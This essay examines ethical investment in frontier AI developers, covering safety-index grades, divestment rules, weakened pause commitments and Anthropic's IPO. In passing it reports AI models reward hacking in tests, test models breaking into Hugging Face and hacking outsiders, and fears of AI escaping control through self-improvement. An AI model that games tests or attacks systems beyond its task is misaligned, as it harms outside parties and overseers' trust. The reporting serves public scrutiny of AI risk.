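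The three investors knew that their reputations might make Anthropic look better than it was, and each said it was prepared to sell if the company failed to live up to its values. That test is much looser than the Sudan campaigners' written ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development if its safety measures fell behind. It also refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Kubzansky called the refusal "our investment thesis in action" in ImpactAlpha's *After Anthropic showdown, investors seek guardrails for responsible AI*, and said he was as confident as ever in the company. A foundation that cared most about the promise to pause could have judged the same few weeks differently and sold.

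According to Ellmen, the shares had risen about fiftyfold by October 2026, which would make the original stake worth about $375 million. Anthropic went public in November, so ordinary funds can now make the same choice.

### How the AI Safety Index grades developers

An investor who wants a firmer criterion than "values" can use the institute's index, published in July 2026. The institute chose the nine companies by looking at how capable their models were, whether they were still investing in new ones, and where they were based. It included at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia, which partly explains why the French developer Mistral is in the index.

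Its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six domains. Most of it was public, such as technical reports, company policies, test results and news coverage. They also sent the companies a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered.

Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each in the domains they knew best. They could choose how to weigh the indicators within a domain, but they graded each company against fixed descriptions rather than against the other companies. On existential safety, which covers preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities, an A requires a comprehensive strategy with measurable safeguards. A C means a basic strategy, a D a weak one, and an F no credible strategy. Using a scale from 0 for an F to 4 for an A, the institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged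 the six domains to get an overall score.

| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
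| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The institute gives OpenAI a C+ in one place in its text but a C in its table. The C fits OpenAI's score, which is just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+.

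All six domains count equally, so a company with weak plans for controlling very powerful AI can make up for them by being open about other things. If the reviewers had given Anthropic zero for existential safety, its overall score would still have been about 2.4, enough to keep its C+ and first place.

The institute also campaigns, and in October 2025 it organised a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe and controllable. One of the 37 indicators records whether a company has endorsed the statement, and another records whether it answered the institute's survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that several reviewers share the institute's concerns about advanced AI.

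A pessimistic panel might give every company a lower grade without changing the ranking. Mistral made the more specific complaint to Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models for anyone to run and modify. It argued that open models let customers add the safety controls they need, and that they are a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. An investor who fears concentrated power more than misuse might well rank Mistral higher. An investor who agrees with the institute about superintelligence has little reason to own shares in any company trying to build it, whatever its grade.

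### A Sudan-style list for AI

A fund could copy the Sudan campaigners' method by using the index to test companies and basing its letters on the institute's advice to each one. For example, it could ask DeepSeek to publish a safety framework and a whistleblower policy, and ask xAI to build a proper safety team and tie its danger thresholds to binding safeguards. The fund would sell its stake in any company that still failed in the next edition of the index.

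How many companies it sold would depend on the pass mark:

| Rule | Sold if they don't improve | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| No overall F | xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral | the other six |
| At least a C overall | those three, Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| No F on existential safety | the same six | the same three |
| At least a C on existential safety | all nine | none |

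The last two rules differ only in whether a D counts as a pass. A fund that accepts a "weak strategy" can own three developers. The institute's panel found that even these three had no explicit strategy for keeping such systems under control, but it ranked them ahead of the others for their research and their support for outside researchers. A fund that requires a basic strategy excludes the whole industry, as the Dutch pension fund PFZW very nearly did with its Paris test for oil companies.

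Small changes in the scores can also change which companies a fund excludes. Google DeepMind passes the second rule by a hundredth of a point. xAI needs another 0.05 points to rise above an F. Since the overall score averages six domains, xAI could do this by gaining 0.3 points in one domain, roughly the difference between a D and a D+. Returning the survey, which it skipped for the first time in 2026, might provide some of that. If xAI's grade rose this way, a fund would have to take it off the list even though its models were no safer.

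The list can change quickly too. In the previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025), no company had an overall F, so the first rule would have excluded nobody. xAI scored 1.17 in that edition, and Mistral wasn't included.

Another problem is that a deadline tied to the next edition has no fixed date. At the start of December 2026, the Future of Life Institute was still presenting the summer index as the current one and had not published a winter edition. By then the evidence behind the grades was six months old, and most of the companies had released new models. Kansas, by contrast, bought a new list of companies in Sudan every month.

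The graded businesses also don't always match the shares an investor can sell. SpaceX, a rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026, so a fund that excludes xAI has to decide whether to exclude SpaceX too. Google DeepMind is part of a much larger group. The Sudan campaigners had a similar difficulty with PetroChina and its parent. A fund would need a rule on ownership before it sent its first letter.

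### Judging companies by what they publish

The index depends heavily on what companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify their claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. It often can't tell whether a company is doing little or just disclosing little. It also can't assess how well companies protect their models from theft, because companies rarely reveal this.

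Outside testing can fill part of the gap. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker covering 17 tests that Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched in December 2026. One test measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. This happened in 0.8 per cent of cases for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 per cent for two of Anthropic's models, 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

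These results support the claim that developers differ, and they don't rely on what the developers say about themselves. But they agree only partly with the index. Google ranks third in the index and its Flash model did very badly on this test, yet two other Google models came first at resisting instructions that attackers had hidden in text. Some of the differences may therefore be between models rather than companies. Tests of finished models also can't show whether a company would delay a launch if it found something alarming.

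A related complaint is that companies can earn good grades by writing good documents. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no safety framework of their own, but reviewers gave them a little credit for signing shared commitments, though one reviewer dismissed those commitments as generic. The Chinese oil company CNPC benefited similarly when San Francisco's reviewers noted its new compliance manual.

Between December 2025 and July 2026, Anthropic and Meta each rewrote their safety frameworks and removed a commitment to stop development in dangerous circumstances. Yet between the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and a later edition, Anthropic's framework grade rose from C+ to B- and Meta's from D+ to C-. The new frameworks were more detailed, and Anthropic's provided for outside review of its risk reports in some cases. The grading panel also had one new member, which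 may have affected the averages. Even so, an investor who bought shares because these grades had improved would have rewarded both companies for frameworks with weaker commitments on the point many critics cared about most.

Reviewers sometimes look beyond the documents. They judged Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it. Published policies are also useful in a way that test results are not, because outsiders can hold a company to them. If Anthropic had not published its promise to pause, critics could not have accused the company of going back on it.

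### Four weaker promises to pause

Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, committed it to pause the training of more powerful models, or delay their release, whenever its safety procedures couldn't keep up. The February 2026 version commits it to delay only until it no longer believes it has a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that the danger depends on what several developers do, and that it could be counterproductive for one developer to take strict precautions regardless of what its rivals do.

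Three other developers have made similar changes. OpenAI used to promise to release only models whose remaining risk it rated medium or lower. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI would still halt development at the most dangerous level until it has specified safeguards, but it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote in its first framework that it "would" put development on hold and in its second that it "may", then dropped the commitment in its third. Meta replaced "Stop" at its most dangerous level with "Develop with Mitigations".

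Anthropic makes a serious argument that a pause by a careful developer may make things worse if a careless one then takes the lead. But when each company's precautions depend on its rivals', the least careful developer can loosen everyone's standards. The institute's reviewers thought this would encourage a race to the bottom, and one said that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

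The institute advises Anthropic to restore the missing promise to pause, so a fund could make that its condition for holding shares. This would be far more expensive than publishing a whistleblower policy. A developer that paused could lose its best customers, so managers would want a much larger reward for agreeing to do so. Investors therefore seem most likely to win inexpensive improvements, as the Sudan campaigners did.

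The fund would also have to look beyond the wording of a developer's commitments. In its framework, xAI still promises to shut a system down completely until the company has a more targeted response. But reviewers found no procedure connecting its danger thresholds to decisions about releasing models, and gave it an F overall. A rule that required only a promise to stop might favour xAI over Anthropic.

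Developers still practise some voluntary restraint. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, by early December 2026 Amodei had published an essay describing steps Anthropic had taken on its own towards the legislation he wanted, and OpenAI had agreed to let some outside evaluators work inside the company. The essay and the agreement both came after the index's cutoff for evidence, so neither counts in the current grades.

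### When the safer company is also racing

Investors who favour a developer for its safety may end up paying for it to develop AI faster. The institute described Anthropic as arguably the leading driver of the race to superintelligence. Several of its reviewers thought Anthropic and OpenAI were both racing to build AI that improves itself.

In the earlier finance example, which already allowed for the favoured company's growth, exclusion left 95 units of harm and conditional holding left 73.5. Suppose the company also has four rivals that each cause 100 units. If they don't react, total harm is 495 under exclusion and 473.5 under conditional holding. But if the favoured company's growth prompts each rival to speed up by 5 per cent, together they add 20 units, and the total under conditional holding rises to 493.5. Conditional holding then loses nearly all of its advantage over exclusion.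 If the rivals speed up by more than about 5.4 per cent, exclusion does better.

An AI developer that pulls ahead gives its rivals a reason to hurry, whereas a coal company that expands may take customers from its competitors and cause them to mine less. The arithmetic is crude, since the risk of a catastrophe doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to a company's spending, but it suggests that an investor should ask how rivals will respond before rewarding the developer with the best safety practice.

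One reply is that the rivals are already going as fast as they can. If so, money for the safer company changes who leads without speeding up the race much. Another is that good practice can spread. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, hopes that its tracker will start a "race to the top". Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside companies, and that firms that once had little interest now took part. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and the retreat from pausing shows that weaker practices can spread too.

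This objection mostly does not apply to the three foundations, because none of their money went to Anthropic. For the same reason, they did little to reward the company.

### Worst at what?

A list of the worst coal companies can differ considerably depending on whether the investor objects to poisoned rivers or to carbon emissions. There is even more disagreement about which AI developers are the worst.

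Anthropic has the highest overall grade in the index, but it was also the company the reviewers named when they criticised military work. They cited a reported link between Claude and an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed about 120 children. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used Claude, and maintained that the use would not have crossed the company's red lines because a human made the final decision. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, found it telling that the company with the highest grade was in that position. Anthropic still received the highest grade for current harms, a domain in which military use is one of nine indicators.

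An investor who cares mainly about war might start instead with Business and Human Rights Centre's *Are pensioners funding the militarisation of AI?*, a briefing based on research with three other organisations. It reports that at least 182 pension funds have invested in companies developing high-risk AI, and names 32 companies that have offered generative AI for military or national security purposes or have links to such work. The 32 include Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai.

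The briefing names companies without ranking them, and its tests are broad enough to include both Anduril, which makes weapons, and Thinking Machines Lab, which is listed because of an announcement that one of its advisers had joined the US Army Reserve. Google, Meta and Alibaba are missing because the researchers concentrated on private companies, where investors have less information and no shareholder votes, so a fund shouldn't treat their absence as a clean record.

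QuitGPT, a consumer boycott, singled out OpenAI for different reasons. *Is any AI safe from your boycott?*, an article in Imperial College London's student newspaper, Felix, traces the campaign to reports that American immigration authorities were using OpenAI's technology and that the company's president had given $25 million to Donald Trump's main political fund. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon in March 2026 brought the campaign more attention. By the campaign's own estimate, four million people have taken part, though "taking action" can mean many things.

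Some of these objections are about OpenAI's products, but the donation is a matter of one executive's politics and has no direct bearing on how carefully the company tests its models. OpenAI's risk assessment was the best of the nine. Many people who left ChatGPT apparently went to Claude. In a poll of Felix's Instagram followers, two-thirds of those who switched chose it. Investors who followed the boycott would sell OpenAI and perhaps buy Anthropic, but the military briefing is a reason to avoid both.

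A fund that applied both safety and military exclusions would have few developers left. Excluding developers with an overall grade of F removes xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, and the military briefing's list also removes Anthropic, OpenAI and Z.ai. Of the remaining three, Google and Meta have reversed earlier bans on military work, so a consistent military test would probably exclude them too. That leaves Alibaba, which scored a D-, has no published safety framework and denies American allegations of ties to the Chinese military.

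## Treating the race to build frontier AI as the wrong

Jacob Coxon trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, the two developers with the best grades in the AI Safety Index. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026). He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, while those at Anthropic understood it well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He thought this excused neither company. An investor who agrees has little use for a ranking of developers, because they have all joined the race that the investor considers wrong.

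### Why even a careful developer might be in the wrong

A developer that pulls ahead speeds up its rivals, even if it is careful itself. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field". He thinks leading is still worthwhile because a leading company can also pull its rivals towards better safety practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is drawing its rivals into a race on capability and a race on safety at once, and that even the best safety practice is still "woefully inadequate". Amodei also accepts that a company can set an example without leading, though a less powerful one, which weakens the case for leading.

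A careful developer may also make the industry look respectable. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes the commentator Liron Shapira, who accepts that Anthropic's staff are sincerely worried but complains that their building AI anyway "makes it okay for anybody to build AI".

The argument also depends on whether developers can control what they are building. The main worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors faster than people can check them. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Fortune reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic hope more powerful models will work out how to make later ones safe, which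 would mean creating some of the risk before they know how to remove it.

Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, and some critics suspect AI companies of exaggerating the power of their products. But admitting that there is no plan would be unlikely to attract investors. He also thinks the risk from present models is low, so an investor who accepts his view objects more to what the companies are trying to build than to what they sell now.

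Finally, the danger falls on people who never agreed to it, including those who own no shares and use no chatbots. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence and made strong public support one condition for lifting it. InfoCom's *Νομπελίστες και ερευνητές ζητούν την απαγόρευση της «υπερνοημοσύνης»* (2025) reports the institute's own poll, in which about 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is proven safe or controllable. Only 5 per cent wanted fast, unregulated development.

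A campaigner's poll calls for some caution. If every individual had a right to refuse, that right would also count against a ban, because a patient who dies waiting for a drug that AI could have found did not consent to the ban. The consent argument is more convincing as a claim about who should decide. A few companies should not decide for everyone by building the technology first, and Amodei agrees that society must have a say.

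These premises fit AI better than coal. One coal company gives another no reason to poison a river, but in the race to build frontier AI, developers cut corners partly because their competitors are moving fast.

### From the race to the shareholder

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the "MisAnthropic Statement". At least 80 researchers, executives and academics signed it, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). They accused Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who signed, urged people to think twice before buying the shares and risking "the lives of their loved ones".

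Tegmark's appeal applies the race argument directly to investors, but the statement is a weaker basis for excluding the industry. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) points out that the signatories include Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development. He presumably doesn't think the race is wrong. The signatories all charge that Anthropic is not the safe company it claims to be, and an investor could act on that by selling Anthropic and buying OpenAI. Another signatory, the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, helped make the case in *Exit vs. Voice* for voting shares rather than selling them.

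In *Financing Our Final Hour*, Kemp, Belfield and colleagues (2024) extend the ethics of divestment to AI more systematically. They name advanced AI, along with autonomous weapons and bioengineering, as possible "next battlegrounds" for investor campaigns. They argue that it is wrong to fund or profit from an activity that contributes to the risk of any global catastrophe, because it could destroy an enormous number of lives. They require only that the risk be plausible given current scientific knowledge, not that its probability be agreed.

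That standard is easy to meet, and a fund that applied it consistently would have to consider leaving parts of biotechnology too. Kemp and colleagues count pressing companies from the inside as part of an investor campaign, and they separately discuss technologies that can do good as well as harm. They do not conclude that investors must sell their holdings in every AI developer.

They also make a financial argument. A very large fund owns a slice of almost the whole economy, so it loses money when one of its companies damages the others. Suppose a fund owns 1 per cent of every listed company, and an AI system causes $300 billion of damage to them. The fund loses $3 billion. If the chance of that is 10 per cent, the expected loss is $300 million, which the fund should set against its gains from owning AI developers. But the fund would still own the damaged companies after selling the developers,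 so the argument gives it a reason to slow the race but hardly any reason to sell.

The financial argument for divesting fails altogether when the risk is extinction. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) calls buying the shares "both perverse and sensible". The buyer makes money if the fears are wrong, and nobody will be alive to bear the loss if they are right. Investors therefore can't rely on share prices to reflect the danger, and those who want to stay out need a moral reason.

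Coxon himself still owned part of OpenAI. He called the stake "blood money" but at first intended to keep it. After people mocked him, he promised to give its full value to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). The donation would answer the complaint that he was profiting from a wrong, but it could slow OpenAI down only through what the recipients did with the money.

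### Stopping the race or slowing it

People who call the race wrong disagree about whether anyone should be building frontier AI at all. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they want governments to stop it everywhere. PauseAI, a campaign group, wants an international pause until developers can show that going further is safe. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a law to bar superintelligent models. Protesters outside Anthropic's offices on the day of its stock market debut demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement.

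Others object only to the speed. Coxon supports the technology overall and wants political action to slow the companies down, though he also thinks Anthropic should refuse to pursue recursive self-improvement. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, expects research to continue at the same pace but thinks companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This much narrower restraint would do little about the danger Hubinger described, because a company can use AI to build better AI without releasing anything.

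Even people who doubt that the race will lead to recursive self-improvement can condemn it. The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks talk of such self-improvement is a rhetorical crutch, but he also argues that people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning care less about the damage they do along the way.

These views lead to different portfolios. For Yudkowsky and Soares, a company trying to build superintelligence is like a cigarette maker, and better conduct can't make it acceptable. A supporter of PauseAI would exclude the same developers today but could reinvest later. Someone who objects only to the speed could own a developer that slowed down, although one developer can't end the race by slowing down alone. Newport objects to recklessness, which might justify selling shares in some developers and keeping others.

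### Trouble at more than one developer

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's Claude also hacked outsiders during cybersecurity tests. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* recounts how Anthropic told Congress in a letter that this was best understood as the result of a misconfigured test, and later walked the letter back. The evidence on Google's models is milder. Gray Swan caught one of them exploiting loopholes in most of its test runs.

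In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, and that every developer should act as if the attack on Hugging Face had happened to it. He has an interest in presenting the problem as industry-wide. Still, the two clearest cases came from the developers with the best safety grades, so an investor who had bought only those two companies would have avoided neither case.

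That counts against relying on a short list of offenders, but less than it might seem, because developers that test and disclose more will also report more trouble. Newport called OpenAI's experiments reckless, and if he is right, a more careful company could have avoided them. The incidents show that some of today's models will attack targets nobody asked them to attack, but they don't establish whether every possible way of developing such models is too dangerous.

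### What the developers concede

The same month, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and the total later passed 1,200. Among them were Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. The signers warned of "a real risk" that AI would advance beyond human understanding or control, and said that competition put pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research if that became necessary.

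The letter's signatories asked for a way to slow AI development, without demanding that anyone use it yet. They disagreed about how useful it would be. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberately pacing AI would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred planning to panicking, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies, as Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

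In September Amodei went further and wrote that the industry must improve its models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of agents could do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group might be able to take over much of the internet. Under his plan, outside evaluators would first work inside each company, a step Anthropic promised to accept regardless of what its rivals did. Democratic countries and their companies would then agree on limits, and finally the United States would seek an understanding with China.

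He said that pacing does not mean halting. In November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be safe. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The same essay proposed laws that would limit speed to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

In these statements, the companies concede most of the facts in the argument against the race, including that they push each other on and may lose control. But neither the letter nor Amodei's plan calls for investors to leave, and both favour a coordinated slowdown that would keep investors in. If all the developers slow down together, none loses customers to another. Amodei wrote that coordination would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Hürriyet Daily News reported that OpenAI's finance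 chief, Sarah Friar, said slower releases would not undermine revenue growth.

Shareholders may be less relaxed once a slowdown begins. Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its stock market debut, and The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* doubts that the pressure on a listed company to report growth every quarter is compatible with a global slowdown. Investors who believed what Amodei said could keep their shares to counter that pressure, by telling the board they would accept lower profits.

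Such an investor would need a demanding condition. Support for pacing is too easy to give, since the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all backed Amodei's proposal soon after he published it, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. A chief executive can express support in a social media post, so this condition won't distinguish one company from another. Coxon's demand that a company refuse recursive self-improvement is harder to meet. Anthropic probably fails it, because it told prospective investors that each Claude helps build the next in a "virtuous cycle", according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*.

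The pressure to race doesn't excuse developers for taking part. Blaming each one may seem unfair if, as the letter suggests, no company can slow the race by itself. But a developer can still leave, just as the oil company F could close its fields and bear the cost. The pressure makes leaving expensive, which is a good reason for governments to act.

### When removing the worst developer is enough

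An invented example shows when a short list would reduce the danger and when it wouldn't. Suppose four developers each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe over ten years and a careless fifth has a 4 per cent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.99⁴ × 0.96 = 7.8 per cent

If the careless developer shut down and nobody took its place, the total would fall by half, to 3.9 per cent. If all five developers instead had a 1.6 per cent chance each, the total would be almost the same, at 7.7 per cent, but removing one would only lower it to 6.2 per cent.

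Racing makes everyone less careful. If it raises each developer's risk by half, the results are:

| Situation | One careless developer | Five equal developers |
|---|---|---|
| All five, no race | 7.8 per cent | 7.7 per cent |
| All five, racing | 11.5 per cent | 11.4 per cent |
| Worst or any one removed, the rest still racing | 5.9 per cent | 9.3 per cent |

Removing a developer does more good than ending the race if it is the only careless one, but less if five developers are equally careless. The second case seems closer to the truth for the gravest risks, since no developer got better than a D+ for existential safety.

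The developer whose presence in the race adds the most risk may be one of the careful ones. Suppose one of the four careful developers leads, and its lead causes all the racing. Its own risk is only 1.5 per cent, but if it stopped and the others relaxed, the total would fall from 11.5 to 6.9 per cent. A list of the worst offenders would never include it. In practice, the second-placed developer might set the pace instead, and then removing the leader would achieve little.

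It is also generous to assume that the developers' risks are independent. Developers use similar methods, so they may share the same flaw. In the extreme case, either all five equal developers cause a catastrophe or none does, and the total risk is 1.6 per cent whether there are five developers or one. Excluding individual companies would then not reduce the risk until the last one had gone.

### Would less careful developers fill the gap?

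Samuel Marks, who works on safety at Anthropic, said that developers carry on partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe they are racing against less responsible rivals. In the example with five equal developers and no race, if one closes and a careless newcomer with a 4 per cent risk replaces it, the total risk rises from 7.7 to 10 per cent.

The strongest reply to the case against the race is that if a careful developer left, less careful ones would take its place. Sudan gives this some support, since state-controlled companies took over oil stakes that Western companies gave up. But every developer can make this argument, and if all five stay because each thinks it is more careful than the rest, at least four are mistaken. Coxon made the same complaint about Anthropic. A developer that relies on this reply should be able to name the rival it is holding back and show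 that the rival would catch up.

That might be hard to show at present. The Algorithmic Bridge argues that two American companies dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch them. If both slowed down, a less careful developer would need time, chips and skilled staff to replace them, and outsiders might use that time to make rules. If only one slowed down, the other would take the lead almost at once.

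A more serious difficulty is that other countries might not pause. The technology analyst Rob Enderle told SiliconANGLE that rival nations could ignore a pause because computing power and research are much harder to monitor than nuclear plants. Anthropic partly agrees. In June 2026 it said that a pause would hold only if the leading developers took part and could show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American. Neither the American nor the Chinese government, the two with the most influence, seems eager to slow down. Donald Trump rejected the idea, and China's Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold China back. Amodei and Mowshowitz both think America's lead is large enough to allow some precautions anyway, though they disagree about how many.

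As with La Mancha's gold mine, though, this gives the company a reason to stay, but it doesn't give any particular fund a reason to own the company. Selling would help a worse developer only if so many investors refused to fund careful developers that those companies fell behind, while careless ones found money elsewhere. A fund that excludes every developer at least avoids favouring the careless ones.

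### What a slowdown would cost

Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He wrote that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is right about the cures, more people will die of these diseases for every year that AI is delayed.

Suppose powerful AI would save 5 million lives a year. A two-year delay would mean 10 million more deaths, or 0.125 per cent of the 8 billion people alive. Counting only people alive today, the delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.125 percentage points. That is a small reduction for anyone who shares Hubinger's estimate. On the same assumptions, a 40-year ban would mean 200 million more deaths and would have to lower the chance by more than 2.5 points. Someone who puts the total risk at 1 per cent could therefore support the delay and oppose the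 ban.

The lost benefits are thus a better argument against stopping for good than against slowing down. People would also keep the models they already have. Friar made this point for OpenAI's investors when she said the amount of intelligence available would be "massive" even if the company stopped today.

### Is frontier AI like coal?

Frontier AI may differ from coal and tobacco, because a developer may one day build very capable AI that stays under control. Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build the technology, so it is a mistake to ask only whether to build it. If he is right, an investor who permanently excludes frontier AI is assuming that no developer will ever build it safely, which nobody knows.

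But the mere possibility of a safer version doesn't justify building the dangerous one. A drug company can't sell an untested medicine on the grounds that a later batch might be safe. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes Anthropic can build AI safely or how he would find out that it couldn't. Without those explanations, investors can't check whether he is keeping his promise to stop.

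An investor persuaded by these arguments would exclude every frontier developer for now and say what would end the exclusion. The investor could use the two conditions in the October 2025 statement, scientific agreement and public support. A company on the Sudan list could meet the campaigners' tests through its own good conduct, but no frontier developer can meet these conditions that way. It would have to help change what governments and its rivals do.

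## What leverage investors have over AI developers

Investors can pressure an AI developer only if they can withhold something it needs. Developers get their money from customers, parent companies, private investors, lenders and buyers of newly issued shares. A pension fund that sells existing shares does not directly reduce any of this funding.

### Where the money comes from

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to companies that make large profits from advertising. As long as those profits pay for the research, the companies don't need to sell new shares, so investors can't withhold funding by refusing to buy them. Selling existing Alphabet shares mostly just transfers part of Google's ownership to other investors.

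xAI's parent is less comfortable. In the first quarter of 2026, SpaceX's AI division lost $2.47 billion, about twice the $1.19 billion operating profit from its satellite internet business, according to Reuters figures repeated in Next Wave Wire's *SpaceX Public Listing Hits Setback After Pension Giant Dismisses Musk's Proposal* (2026). SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed in June, so people who bought those shares are helping to pay for xAI.

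OpenAI still raises money in private rounds, selling new shares to selected investors. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants its latest round to value it at $1.25 trillion before the new money, and that it may list as early as 2027. Pension funds also invest in such rounds. B.T.'s *Anthropics børsnotering giver pensionskasse milliardgevinst* (2026) reports that PKA, a Danish fund, invested in Anthropic a couple of years ago and added money in several later rounds. PKA's money went to the company, unlike that of the three American foundations.

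Refusing to invest also has more effect when a company is young. In 2021 Anthropic's founders were raising hundreds of millions of dollars, so an investor with $100 million could have made a real difference. In November 2026 the same sum was about 0.1 per cent of what the company raised.

Lenders may have more influence than any of these investors. Amodei told CNBC that Anthropic would like to use debt at some point, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). But much of the borrowing for AI is by suppliers, the companies that buy chips, build data centres and rent capacity to developers. Augment, which trades shares in private firms and gains from interest in them, listed in *Anthropic's S-1* a reported chip lease of about $36 billion that would stay off Anthropic's balance sheet. In the prospectus it had to give investors before listing, Anthropic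 warns that if its suppliers can't get affordable finance, computing capacity may be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered".

That is a fairly clear admission that refusing money could slow a developer down. Coal companies had trouble replacing their banks, and data centre builders might too if enough lenders refused. But a data centre can serve any developer, so a bank that won't finance data centres is acting against the whole industry. The bank could be more selective when a data centre is leased to a single developer, and could require outside safety testing in the contract.

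### What refusing Anthropic's shares could do

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record. The offering raised $81.31 billion from 980 million shares sold at $83 each, according to *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026). WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the company sold 956 million of these shares and its seven founders sold just over 23 million. About $79 billion went to Anthropic, before fees, and about $2 billion to the founders. Anthropic also raised $26 billion by selling shares directly to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and the chip manufacturer TSMC.

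Anthropic received about $105 billion in total. Investors who turned down new shares denied money to Anthropic itself, as CalPERS and TIAA-CREF had done with PetroChina in 2000.

That opportunity ended when trading began. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, but Anthropic had already sold its new shares for $83 each. The difference of about $14 a share at the close was worth about $13.5 billion in total, which went to the buyers of the new shares.

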